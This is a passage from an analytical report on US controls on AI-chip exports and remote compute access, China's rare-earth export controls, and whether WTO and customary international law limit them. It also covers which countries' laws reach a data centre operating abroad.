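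TSMC complies with the direct product rule because it needs American machines, spare parts and software, and because its largest customers are American. The rule would not cover a foundry that used no US technology. Its reach therefore depends on foundries needing that technology, and using the rule gives China a reason to build factories without American equipment. This does not settle whether international law allows a state to regulate foreign sales this way.

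### The rules from 2022 to early 2026

The United States issued the first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. They also covered the equipment for making chips (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). Chips were originally restricted only if they exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their connections to other chips, so Nvidia designed versions with slower connections that it could legally sell in China. The October 2023 revision dropped the limit on connection speed, introduced a measure called total processing performance (TPP), and extended the licence requirement to many more countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

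Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20. Chinese buyers imported almost $18 billion worth, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents, before the United States began requiring licences for it in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The United States lifted that restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports itself. Chinese officials evidently saw some value in refusing American chips, which suggests that a shortage is not China's only problem.

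The Biden administration's last attempt, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), was much more ambitious. Known as the AI Diffusion Rule, it would have required licences worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies would have had almost unrestricted access, and arms-embargoed countries almost none. Most countries would have been in the middle tier, each with a default allocation of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The rule also introduced a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, amid protests from industry and American allies.

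Many of its conditions survived in individual deals. The Trump administration applied similar security and customer checks country by country and case by case, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). When it announced an authorisation for certain Middle Eastern countries, for instance, it promised "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Bilateral deals give Washington more room than a published rule to set different terms for each buyer, and make it harder for a government to see what its neighbours have to do.

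In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy on sales to China. It replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but the B200 does not. The conditions include customer checks and a cap on volume at 50 per cent of sales in the United States. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the policy covers only exports from the United States, so a chip packaged in Taiwan would have to pass through the United States first to benefit.

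The withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule also left doubt about which older requirements remained in force. In guidance issued on 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that the 2023 license requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies still applied, including to their subsidiaries in any country (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). Companies needed this guidance about two and a half years after the requirement began, which suggests how confusing the rules had become.

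Morrison Foerster see a clear long-term trend towards tighter controls, "albeit in fits and starts". The irregular pace probably matters as much to foreign buyers as the trend, because a data centre takes years to build and pay for, and the rules on its chips have changed at least once a year since 2022. Even a country on good terms with Washington has some reason to want another supplier.

### The interim final rule of November 2026

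Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import a B200 could often rent one abroad. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, leaves that position partly intact. It requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre that will rent out their capacity, so BIS could restrict renting without redefining it as exporting.

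A supplier now needs a licence for chips that it knows are for a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will directly or indirectly give significant compute to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS will review applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use, are exempt because BIS does not think they pose the same threat to national security.

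"Significant" means more than 12 million aggregate TPP. In H100s, that is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 760 chips

or about 330 B200s. The threshold applies to the compute that such customers can use, whatever the size of the building. It's low by the standards of frontier training. A run that takes 10,000 H100s 100 days would take 760 of them more than three and a half years at the same efficiency. Much smaller training runs, and inference for a fairly large number of users, can easily need more than 760 chips, so the control probably affects a good deal of ordinary commercial business too.

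According to Morrison Foerster, several details make the control hard to avoid by reorganising a business. Data centres that share work over a network count together, and the de minimis allowance does not apply. A data centre that starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold after its chips have arrived needs a licence for the change of use, even if its owner took no part in the original sale. This partly solves the problem that BIS cannot switch off a chip after delivery, because BIS can make the chip's later use a violation and refuse the owner more chips. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

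The second main change requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. The rule also restores older licence requirements that the Diffusion Rule had absorbed for other groups of countries.

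The two requirements overlap, and the exclusion for American companies applies only to the second. Some cases, all involving 2,000 H100s, show how they fit together:

| Data centre | User | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia | Malaysian bank | Yes, because of the destination |
| US-owned, in Malaysia | Malaysian bank | No, if the exporter files the reports |
| US-owned, in Malaysia | Chinese AI developer | Yes, because of the user |
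| German-owned, in Germany | Chinese AI developer | Yes, because of the user |
| German-owned, in Germany | Chinese online shop's recommender system | No, if the exemption's conditions are met |

The first two cases involve the same country, customer and chips, and differ only in who owns the data centre. A Malaysian cloud company has to wait for a licence that Microsoft does not need. BIS presumably thinks it can supervise American companies more easily. But as a result, US hyperscalers will probably gain market share in all five countries, and Malaysia could end up with more AI compute on its territory but less control over it.

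The reports also illustrate Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect. BIS gives up a veto over American companies' shipments to these countries in exchange for regular information about them. The data-centre control has a similar result, because operators and exporters must investigate whether anyone in a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer.

The rule also leaves chip designers in the affected countries fewer ways to show a foundry or packaging company that their chip is not a controlled AI chip. A country that wants to replace Nvidia's chips with a domestic design may therefore still need American permission to have that design manufactured.

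BIS also warned governments that it would monitor countries that "tolerate evasion" and consider import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status for them under US export rules. Export regulations do not usually threaten to restrict a country's unrelated trade. The US also offers its partners incentives, for example through Pax Silica, its coalition on AI supply chains.

The rule's authorship was also unusual. According to a BIS press release (2026), the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The Treasury also led trade talks with China in 2025, so its involvement may mean that the US government now treats chip controls partly as a bargaining tool.

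The rule may still change. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS issued it without the usual prior notice and comment. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster consider some of BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier rental arrangements contestable, and data-centre operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions have an interest in contesting them. The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, but it keeps the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The rescission is unlikely to be controversial.

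### China's controls on rare earths

China's strongest chokepoint is its supply of rare earths, a group of 17 metals used near the start of the supply chain. Manufacturers use them in products such as strong magnets, polishing powders and coatings, and many machines in a chip factory contain rare-earth magnets. China mines most of the world's supply and refines an even larger share. Refining is the harder step to replace.

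China's export controls are based on its Export Control Law of 2020 and on regulations for dual-use goods (those with civilian and military uses) that took effect in December 2024. The regulations let the Ministry of Commerce control some goods made abroad with Chinese materials or technology. They resemble the US rules closely enough that Chinese lawmakers probably borrowed from them.

In April 2025, days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, the ministry began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and related magnets from China. As a result, China's exports of rare-earth magnets in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, according to Chinese customs data, and several foreign carmakers paused production. Also in May, the United States imposed new restrictions on chip-design software for China, then lifted them in July as part of a deal to restore rare-earth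 shipments. China's control over rare earths seems to have forced the United States to lift the software restrictions, though it is hard to be sure because the negotiation covered so many issues.

The ministry went further on 9 October 2025. Its Announcement No. 61 extended the controls to sales between foreign companies. Suppose a Japanese company makes magnets with Chinese dysprosium and sells them to an equipment maker in South Korea. The Japanese company would need a licence from Beijing if the Chinese material made up at least 0.1 per cent of the magnets' value. It would also need one if it had used certain Chinese technology to make them, even with metal from somewhere else. Each part has an American counterpart:

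| Step | US controls on AI chips | China's October 2025 controls on rare earths |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | By TPP and related measures | By listed metals, magnets and other materials |
| Content of foreign-made goods | Usually above 25 per cent of value; no minimum for the data-centre control | 0.1 per cent of value or more |
| Technology used abroad | Specified US technology, software or equipment | Chinese technology for mining, refining, magnet-making or recycling |
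| End use and user | Licence for data centres that serve companies from China and other D:5 countries | Refusal in principle for military users; case-by-case review for advanced chips and for AI with potential military uses |

China's review of advanced chips covered logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, including every leading AI chip, as well as the equipment for making them. In principle, China could therefore have slowed the expansion of a chip factory in Taiwan or Arizona by withholding a licence for a component of a Dutch chipmaking machine.

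The provisions on foreign-made goods did not take effect on 1 December 2025 as planned. Trump and President Xi Jinping reached a truce on 30 October, and China's Commerce Ministry suspended the October measures until 10 November 2026. The United States in turn suspended for a year its rule extending Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. The April licensing system stayed in place. Unless Beijing has renewed the suspension, the October controls have applied since 10 November 2026, nine days before the US data-centre rule took effect. On 17 November the ministry warned of countermeasures if Washington acted unilaterally on remote access (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026).

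China may also find it harder than the United States does to enforce its controls abroad. Tracing 0.1 per cent of a product's value through several suppliers is difficult, and the Chinese authorities have less experience of investigating foreign companies. But China's controls take effect faster, because a factory uses up magnets continuously and may run out within weeks, whereas an AI developer that cannot buy new chips still has its old ones. Over a longer period, the United States probably has the advantage, since other countries know how to refine rare earths and mainly need time and money, while only ASML has managed to sell an EUV machine.

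### How much compute still reaches China

Smuggling is the most direct evidence that chips get past the US controls. Epoch AI estimates, with 90 per cent confidence, that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of all the compute in China. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of the country's compute.

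The range is wide because most smuggling is secret. Publicly alleged cases add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, but many allegations are unproven and some of the chips may not have arrived. Epoch AI combined two estimates, one based on evidence of chips leaving legal supply chains (median about 530,000) and the other on evidence of sales inside China (median about 700,000). The combined estimate depends a lot on what share of diverted compute investigators and journalists have detected, which could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent.

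Other estimates are similar. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, put the cumulative total at 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. His estimate is not independent confirmation of Epoch AI's, because both built on the same earlier work at the Center for a New American Security, which had estimated 140,000 smuggled chips in 2024 alone. More recently, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At OpenAI's ratio of power to compute at the end of 2025, this would be about 1.3 million H100-equivalents. That is towards the top of Epoch AI's range, though the SemiAnalysis figure may include chips that arrived in 2026.

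These totals are a large share of China's AI chips but a small share of the world's. With the median estimate added to their other chips, Chinese companies had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 9 per cent of what manufacturers had sold worldwide. OpenAI alone was using almost as many. The controls have failed to keep advanced chips out of China, but they may have kept its stock small.

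That assumption is reasonable but hard to test, since nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies would have bought in an open market. Prices offer some evidence for it. Smuggled servers can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI, and buyers would not pay this if they could easily get enough chips legally. Huawei's shortage of high-bandwidth memory is further evidence. The controls on memory and manufacturing equipment may matter more than those on finished chips, because they limit what China can make for itself.

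The main argument against the controls is that they have encouraged China to replace foreign chips and to do more with less compute. China relies much less on foreign chips than it did in 2021, although part of that shift would have happened anyway because Beijing has long pursued self-sufficiency. Chinese developers have also kept their models fairly close to the frontier with much less compute. If Chinese factories catch up within a few years, the United States will have given up sales and influence for a short delay. But the delay could cover most of the period in which the controls were supposed to matter if EUV and advanced memory remain out of reach for a decade. Huawei's output so far suggests that the longer delay is more likely, but this evidence comes from only four years of controls that BIS kept revising.

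The effect of the November 2026 rule is even less certain, because there is no good figure for how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad. The smuggling estimates exclude this compute, which was generally legal to rent when Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026. The rule would mostly add paperwork for data centres in South-East Asia and Brazil if Chinese companies rent only a little, but if they rent several hundred thousand H100-equivalents, it could cut their usable compute by more than stopping a year's smuggling would.

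## Does international law limit chip export controls?

Two bodies of international law apply to chip export controls. Trade law, mainly the treaties of the World Trade Organization (WTO), limits how states may restrict exports. Customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them binding, limits how far a state may regulate conduct abroad. A control that complies with one body of law can still violate the other.

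### The ban on export restrictions

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods, binds the United States, China and Taiwan. Article XI forbids members to restrict exports to one another by any means except duties, taxes and other charges, and it explicitly covers export licences. Article XI's own exceptions include one for food shortages but none for security.

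A refusal to license Nvidia B200s for China therefore looks like a breach, though Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, considers it a closer call. No WTO panel (the tribunal that first hears a dispute) has decided whether Article XI covers licences that a state requires for security reasons, and the United States could argue that the drafters meant only licences used to share out a quota. But the rulings on ordinary licences favour China. In 1988 a panel found that Japan had restricted exports by taking up to three months to license shipments of semiconductors. In 1999 another panel held, in a case about Indian imports, that a licence is a restriction if officials are free to refuse it. By that standard, even the case-by-case review that BIS has applied to Nvidia's H200 since January 2026 restricts exports.

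A later ruling on Chinese raw materials slightly helps the United States. The panel accepted that a state may use licences to carry out a measure that one of the GATT's exceptions justifies, as long as officials don't have undefined discretion to refuse them. But the United States would still need an exception to justify its controls.

China also relies on Article I, the most-favoured-nation rule. A member that gives an advantage to exports bound for one country must give the same advantage to like exports bound for every other member. US rules that sort countries into groups with different licence requirements are hard to reconcile with that text. Malaysia or Brazil could make the same complaint about the November 2026 rule.

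### Who decides what security requires

Article XXI(b) of the GATT is a security exception, a clause that lets a state depart from its obligations to protect essential security interests. A member may take any action "which it considers necessary" for that purpose if the action falls into one of three categories:

- (i) It relates to fissionable materials.
- (ii) It relates to traffic in arms, or to traffic in other goods for the direct or indirect purpose of supplying a military establishment.
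- (iii) The member takes it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

Most of the dispute over the GATT's security exception concerns the words "which it considers". The United States has long argued that they leave the decision entirely to the state invoking the exception. In 1949 Czechoslovakia challenged American export licensing under the GATT and lost by 17 votes to 1. The members didn't examine whether the licences broke Article I, because they thought the security exception settled the matter. Czechoslovakia had warned that almost anything could count as part of a country's "war potential", which is still one of the better objections to a broad reading of the exception.

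A WTO panel first ruled on the exception in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), a case Ukraine brought over Russian restrictions on its freight. Russia had made Ukrainian goods bound for Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan by road and rail detour through Belarus, and had banned some of them altogether. It argued that the panel had no power to review a security measure. The panel disagreed. It reasoned that the three categories exist to limit a state's discretion, and would not do so if the state could decide for itself whether it met them. So a panel decides objectively whether there is a war or an emergency. Political and economic differences are not enough by themselves. An emergency means something like armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state.

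The state has much more freedom over the rest. It defines its own essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith and may not relabel trade interests as security interests. The further the situation is from war, the more precisely the state must explain those interests. The measure must also be plausibly connected to them. If it is, the state alone judges whether the measure is necessary. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 clearly amounted to an emergency and the restrictions were plausibly connected to it.

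The United States imposed tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium, arguing that national security required healthy domestic industries. China challenged the tariffs, and in a report published on 9 December 2022, a WTO panel found no emergency and recommended that the United States bring them into line with the GATT (WTO, 2022). The panel required an emergency at least comparable to war in its gravity, according to 小林's Japanese commentary on the case, *米国－通商拡大法232条鉄鋼・アルミ措置*. Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye won similar cases the same day. Later that month another panel ruled against a US requirement to label goods from Hong Kong as Chinese, because relations had not broken down or come close to breaking down.

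*Statements by the United States at the Meeting* (2023), published by the Office of the US Trade Representative, responds that the WTO has no authority to review security measures. It also objects that the panels would make a state wait until the damage was done before protecting itself. This second objection has some force against the 2022 rulings, but less against the 2019 one, which treated latent conflict and heightened tension as possible emergencies. Category (ii) also does not require an emergency. The US delegation was itself divided over the clause in 1947, when some members feared that a purely unilateral exception would let other countries escape the whole agreement.

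The United States proposed a different remedy, a "non-violation" complaint. It lets a member seek compensation when another member's measure, even a lawful one, denies it benefits it could reasonably have expected from the agreement. This might suit an exporter that loses access to a market because of a security tariff. China would find it harder to use because it would have to show that it reasonably expected to be able to buy American chips.

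### Would chip controls pass?

Category (iii) is probably the weaker defence for the United States. Kim (2025) reads the panels' decisions as limiting the exception to war or a complete break in diplomatic, trade and political relations. That is stricter than the 2019 test, but even on a milder reading, the United States' ongoing negotiation of trade truces with China is awkward for this defence.

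Jaffe thinks category (ii) is more promising. Commercial AI chips are not weapons, so the United States would have to show that the trade it restricts at least indirectly supplies a military establishment. Jaffe cites reporting that the Chinese military has acquired Nvidia chips despite the controls. Jaffe also cites a test proposed by the legal scholar Kentaro Ikeda, based on how likely the goods are to reach a military, how sensitive they are, and whether there is military tension between the states. Advanced chips meet all three criteria fairly well.

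China's best reply is that the controls protect an economic lead, and it quotes the US statute's aim of maintaining leadership in science, technology and manufacturing. The US has also used chip restrictions as a bargaining tool, which helps China because governments do not usually trade away measures they consider essential to their security. But they sometimes do, and a panel that asks only for a plausible connection would probably accept the military explanation for exports to China. Requiring a licence for exports to a Malaysian bank is harder to justify. The US would have to argue that chips sent to Malaysia may end up with the Chinese military, and the strength of that argument would depend on evidence of diversion from Malaysia.

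### China's case and the missing court of appeal

China began a WTO dispute (DS615) over the semiconductor controls on 12 December 2022, three days after the steel rulings. It invoked Articles I, X and XI of the GATT and provisions on services, investment and patents. The United States agreed to talks but maintained that the WTO could not review security measures. It let Taiwan join the consultations but not Russia. China has since expanded its complaint several times, most recently in January 2025 after another round of controls.

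China has never asked for a panel, although WTO rules allow a complainant to request one after 60 days of unsuccessful consultations. USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists the dispute as pending, with no proceedings beyond consultations.

China has pursued complaints about other US measures through to a ruling. In January 2026 it won a WTO panel ruling against US tax credits that favoured domestic components, according to South Centre's *IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform* (2026). Self-interest may better explain its restraint over chips. A defeat would give the controls a legal endorsement, while a victory that narrowed the security exception would also weaken the defence of China's own controls on rare earths.

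Even a victory at the WTO would be hard to enforce. The losing side can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has had no members since late 2020 because the United States has blocked appointments. WTO members cannot adopt the panel's report until the appeal is over, and without adoption the winner cannot get WTO permission to retaliate. The Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body* summarises the US complaints about the body, which include missed deadlines, treating earlier decisions as binding precedent, and creating obligations that members never agreed to.

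An appeal therefore suspends a case indefinitely. The United States appealed the steel rulings in January 2023, so it did not have to change its tariffs, according to *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports*. Trade Law Daily's *WTO Establishes Dispute Panel in China-US IRA Dispute* (2024) reported that the Hong Kong labelling case was still unresolved in September 2024. The United States complained that China and Türkiye had meanwhile retaliated over steel without permission, as one might expect when an appeal blocks authorized retaliation.

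The paralysis affects some members more than others. In 2020 a group that included China and the European Union set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, whose members accept binding arbitration of appeals among themselves. Japan joined in 2023. The EU or Japan could therefore take a case against Chinese rare-earth controls to a final ruling, but China has no such route against the United States.

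### The rare earths case of 2014

The United States, the EU and Japan challenged China's export quotas and duties on rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum at the WTO. China defended the quotas as a way to conserve scarce resources, but in 2014 the panel found that they mainly served industrial policy. The Appellate Body, which still had members then, upheld the result. China abolished the quotas at the start of 2015.

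China's 2025 export controls are not necessarily as vulnerable as the restrictions it defended in 2014. China did not invoke the security exception then, despite the military uses of the restricted materials. The 2025 controls rely on licences and, much like the American ones, give military use as a reason for refusal. China also accepted stricter limits on export duties than most members when it joined the WTO, but those limits do not cover licences. If supplying a military "indirectly" is broad enough to include selling a commercial AI chip, it probably also includes selling a magnet that can go into a missile. China and the United States may therefore both want a broader reading of the exception than the one China argued for in DS615.

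### Is renting a chip trade in goods?

A Chinese developer that rents compute in Malaysia is buying a service, not importing hardware, so a different WTO treaty is relevant, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Weymouth points out that the GATS covers digital services only where members have scheduled commitments, and that the division between goods and services fits AI badly.

The GATS, which covers services, has no general ban on export restrictions like the one for goods in Article XI of the GATT. Its main obligations concern how a state treats foreign services and suppliers. If the United States directly forbade American cloud companies to serve Chinese customers, China would have trouble finding an obligation that the ban broke. China did make a GATS claim in DS615, but it concerns only whether the United States administers its restrictions on the activities of Americans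 reasonably and impartially.

The November 2026 rule differs because its licences apply to the chips. It restricts trade in a physical product, even though its purpose is to restrict a service, so China can reasonably argue that Article XI of the GATT applies. The service element would not defeat this argument, because the Appellate Body held in 1997, in a dispute over bananas, that the same measure can fall under both the GATT and the GATS. The two treaties have similarly worded security exceptions, so the United States would have a similar defence under either.

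Many of these chips never pass through the United States. Article XI covers restrictions on goods "destined for the territory" of another member and doesn't expressly require them to leave from the restricting state's territory. It is unsettled whether the article applies to American control of a shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia. Jaffe leaves the legality of extraterritorial controls for further research.

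### Grounds for regulating sales abroad

Customary law distinguishes between making rules about conduct abroad and enforcing them there. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory without permission. US inspectors therefore can't search a warehouse in Johor unless Malaysia agrees. The court gave states much wider freedom to apply their laws to events abroad in cases before their own courts. Most lawyers now think a state needs a genuine connection to what it regulates, and they recognise several kinds.

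Suppose a Taiwanese company with no American owner sells servers containing Nvidia B200 chips to a Malaysian buyer. Some of the usual grounds for jurisdiction support US control of this sale much more strongly than others.

Territory is the least controversial basis for jurisdiction. A state can regulate what happens within its borders, including an act that begins or ends there. This sale neither begins nor ends in the United States. Its link to US territory is the technology behind the chip, which the United States in effect treats as carrying US jurisdiction with it. But customary international law recognizes the nationality of people, companies, ships and aircraft, and has no settled equivalent for goods or technology.

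The nationality principle allows a state to regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they are. It would easily cover a sale by Nvidia, but not one by the Taiwanese company.

The effects doctrine lets a state regulate conduct abroad that has direct, substantial and foreseeable consequences at home. American and European authorities use it against foreign cartels that raise prices in their markets. A server sale to Malaysia has a much less direct effect, since the chips would first have to reach a Chinese user who did something harmful with them.

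The protective principle lets a state act against foreign conduct that threatens its security or essential functions. It fits the controls' stated purpose best. But its standard examples are spying and counterfeiting the state's currency, which most states consider crimes. Selling a server is ordinary business, and the principle would have few limits if it covered anything that might strengthen a rival.

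A Dutch court in The Hague considered most of these arguments in 1982. The Reagan administration had expanded its controls on exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union to cover foreign subsidiaries of American companies and foreign firms using American technology. Sensor, a Dutch subsidiary of a Texan company, refused to deliver seismic equipment that it had sold to a French buyer for use in the Soviet Union. The court ordered Sensor to deliver. It treated the company as Dutch, found that the export had no direct effect in the United States, and rejected the protective principle as a basis for American jurisdiction. The European Community also protested that goods and technology have no nationality. The administration withdrew the measures that November, after a serious quarrel with its allies.

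The foreign direct product rule has a stronger security case than the pipeline controls did, because advanced chips have clearer military uses than seismic equipment. Its defenders can also argue that it mostly sets conditions on access to American technology, since no one has to buy American machines and a state is generally free to decide whom its companies supply. On this view, a foreign company that breaks the conditions loses future supplies, a penalty imposed within the United States. This is probably the best argument for the rule, but it works less well for criminal penalties or for a later owner that never agreed to any conditions. It also assumes that foundries have alternatives to American machines, which is not true at the leading edge.

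State practice is changing too. Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands have mostly cooperated with American chip controls, and China has adopted a similar rule for goods made abroad with its rare earths. Practice can create customary law, but only if states follow it because they believe the law permits or requires it. Cooperation under pressure is weak evidence of that belief, and China still objects to the American rule. That rule's legality is contested, and the case for it is good when it covers sales by American companies but much weaker when it covers sales between foreigners.

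### Firms between two laws

Some states forbid companies from obeying another state's extraterritorial rules. The EU's blocking statute dates from 1996, when the United States threatened foreign companies that did business with Cuba, Iran and Libya. It prohibits EU companies from complying with the foreign laws in its annex, bars the recognition of foreign judgments based on them, and lets companies sue for their losses. A company can ask the European Commission for permission to comply with a listed law if not complying would seriously damage it.

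The annex lists American sanctions on Cuba and Iran but not the chip controls, so the statute does not stop a German data-centre operator from obeying BIS.

China's rules are more flexible. A January 2021 order lets the Ministry of Commerce prohibit compliance with a foreign measure that unjustifiably stops Chinese companies from trading with a third country. That description fits US limits on renting compute in Malaysia better than limits on direct American exports to China. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, adopted later that year, forbids any organisation to carry out discriminatory foreign restrictions against Chinese companies, which can sue in Chinese courts.

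A German operator with a subsidiary in Shanghai could therefore face incompatible duties. If it keeps renting 2,000 H100s to a Chinese developer without a licence, BIS may cut off its supply of chips. If it ends the contract, the developer may sue it in China. International law has no general rule for which state should give way when both have some basis for regulating the same conduct. A US court may take the foreign prohibition into account, but it won't necessarily excuse the company.

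Companies try to avoid the choice. They ask for licences or exemptions, separate their Chinese business from the rest, or let a contract expire and give a commercial reason. The EU's highest court made that last tactic riskier in 2021, in a dispute between Iran's Bank Melli and Telekom Deutschland. The court held that a company need not normally explain why it ends a contract, but if the evidence suggests that it was obeying a listed US law, it must prove otherwise. The court also told national judges to weigh the losses the company would suffer by disobeying the US law.

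When companies can't avoid choosing between two states' conflicting laws, they tend to obey the state that can hurt them more. Many large European companies left Iran after the United States restored its sanctions in 2018, despite the EU's blocking statute, because they needed American customers and banks. A data centre that needs Nvidia chips depends on the United States in much the same way. China has more leverage than the EU had then because it can threaten a company's sales in China or its supply of rare earths, so its blocking rules may be more effective.

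### Bargaining has mattered more than law

No international ruling has ended or softened a chip control. The United States has relaxed its controls for other reasons. It abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule after protests from industry and allies, and lifted its limits on chip-design software as part of a deal over rare earths. Legal doubts may have discouraged some controls that were never published, but Washington's public position, that WTO panels have no authority over such controls, offers little evidence of this.

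International law mostly gives other governments arguments against the American controls. China can present its countermeasures as a response to unlawful conduct, and a government under American pressure can give a legal reason for refusing to help. The law may restrain America's partners more. The Netherlands licenses ASML's exports as an EU member, and the EU and China have agreed to binding appeals in WTO disputes. If China challenged the Dutch controls, it could get a final ruling, which it cannot get on the American ones.

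## Whose law applies to a data centre abroad?

Suppose a Brazilian hospital group trains a model to read X-rays in a data centre in Finland. A US cloud company owns the data centre, and the chips inside are Nvidia's. Brazilian law still applies to what the hospitals do with patient records. The data centre is subject to several other claims:

| Source of the claim | What it can require | What it can forbid |
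|---|---|---|
| Finland and the EU, as hosts | Permits, data protection, evidence for Finnish investigators | Operating without a permit; some transfers of data abroad |
| United States, as the owner's home | Disclosure of data that the company controls | Service to people and organisations under US sanctions |
| United States, as the chip designer's home | Licences for the chips, sometimes with reports on their use | Supplying chips for restricted users |
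| The provider's contract | Payment, identity checks, compliance with US export rules | Uses that the terms of service rule out |

Only Finland can send police into the building, so the United States has to act through the companies. For now, it can use them both to demand the data and to control the supply of chips. If a French company bought the data centre, the United States would lose most of its power to demand the data but keep its power over the supply of chips.

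Cloud contracts can extend the effects of a provider's legal obligations to its customers. US sanctions law may not bind a Brazilian hospital, but these contracts commonly let the provider suspend an account if serving the customer would break a law that binds the provider. A contract can't exempt the provider from such laws, so a promise never to disclose the hospital's data is no defence against a valid American warrant.

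### Demands for data held abroad

The US claim to data abroad comes from the CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act) of 2018. In 2013 American investigators obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and an appeals court agreed in 2016 that the warrant did not cover emails stored in Ireland. Congress passed the Act before the Supreme Court could rule. A provider must now disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever the data are. The Act also applies to foreign providers that do enough business in the United States to fall under US jurisdiction. In the Finnish example it would cover the X-rays, and probably the trained model if the hospitals stored it with the provider.

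The CLOUD Act is more limited than its reputation suggests. To read the content of files, investigators need a warrant from a judge, based on probable cause that the files contain evidence of a crime. The Act doesn't permit the bulk collection that European critics often fear. That fear applies better to section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which intelligence agencies have collected foreigners' communications from US providers without a separate warrant for each target. The CLOUD Act also gives the US government no power to order a shutdown, and it doesn't oblige providers to decrypt data. If only the customer has the key, the provider can hand over only unreadable data.

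A provider can also ask a US court to cancel a demand that would make it break foreign law. The CLOUD Act spells out this right only for countries that have an agreement with the United States under the Act, such as the United Kingdom and Australia. The EU has been negotiating one since 2019. For data in Finland, the company has to rely on the judge's general discretion to consider foreign interests. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not recognise a foreign court's order to transfer personal data unless it rests on an international agreement, though other grounds for the transfer may exist. The company could therefore face conflicting legal obligations, depending on which countries have signed agreements with the United States.

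Other governments make claims like the American one. The 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime already required its parties to let their authorities demand data controlled by a person on their territory. The EU's e-Evidence Regulation of 2023 lets European prosecutors demand data from service providers wherever the data are. But the United States gains much more from such a rule than Finland does, because American companies hold much more of the world's data.

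China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work, and its Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when security agencies need data for national security or a criminal investigation. Neither law expressly orders companies to hand over data they store abroad, and lawyers disagree about whether the laws bind Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, nevertheless list both China and the United States among the countries whose laws compel companies to provide data wherever they store it.

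In practice, a parent company in Shenzhen can tell its subsidiary to send the data, and the parent would have little chance of defeating a security agency's demand in a Chinese court. There is little public evidence about how often this happens, so customers have to judge the risk mostly from the wording of the laws and their trust in the Chinese government. China is stricter about demands from abroad for data stored in China, which organisations there may not give to foreign courts or police without official approval.

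### Who operates data centres outside the United States

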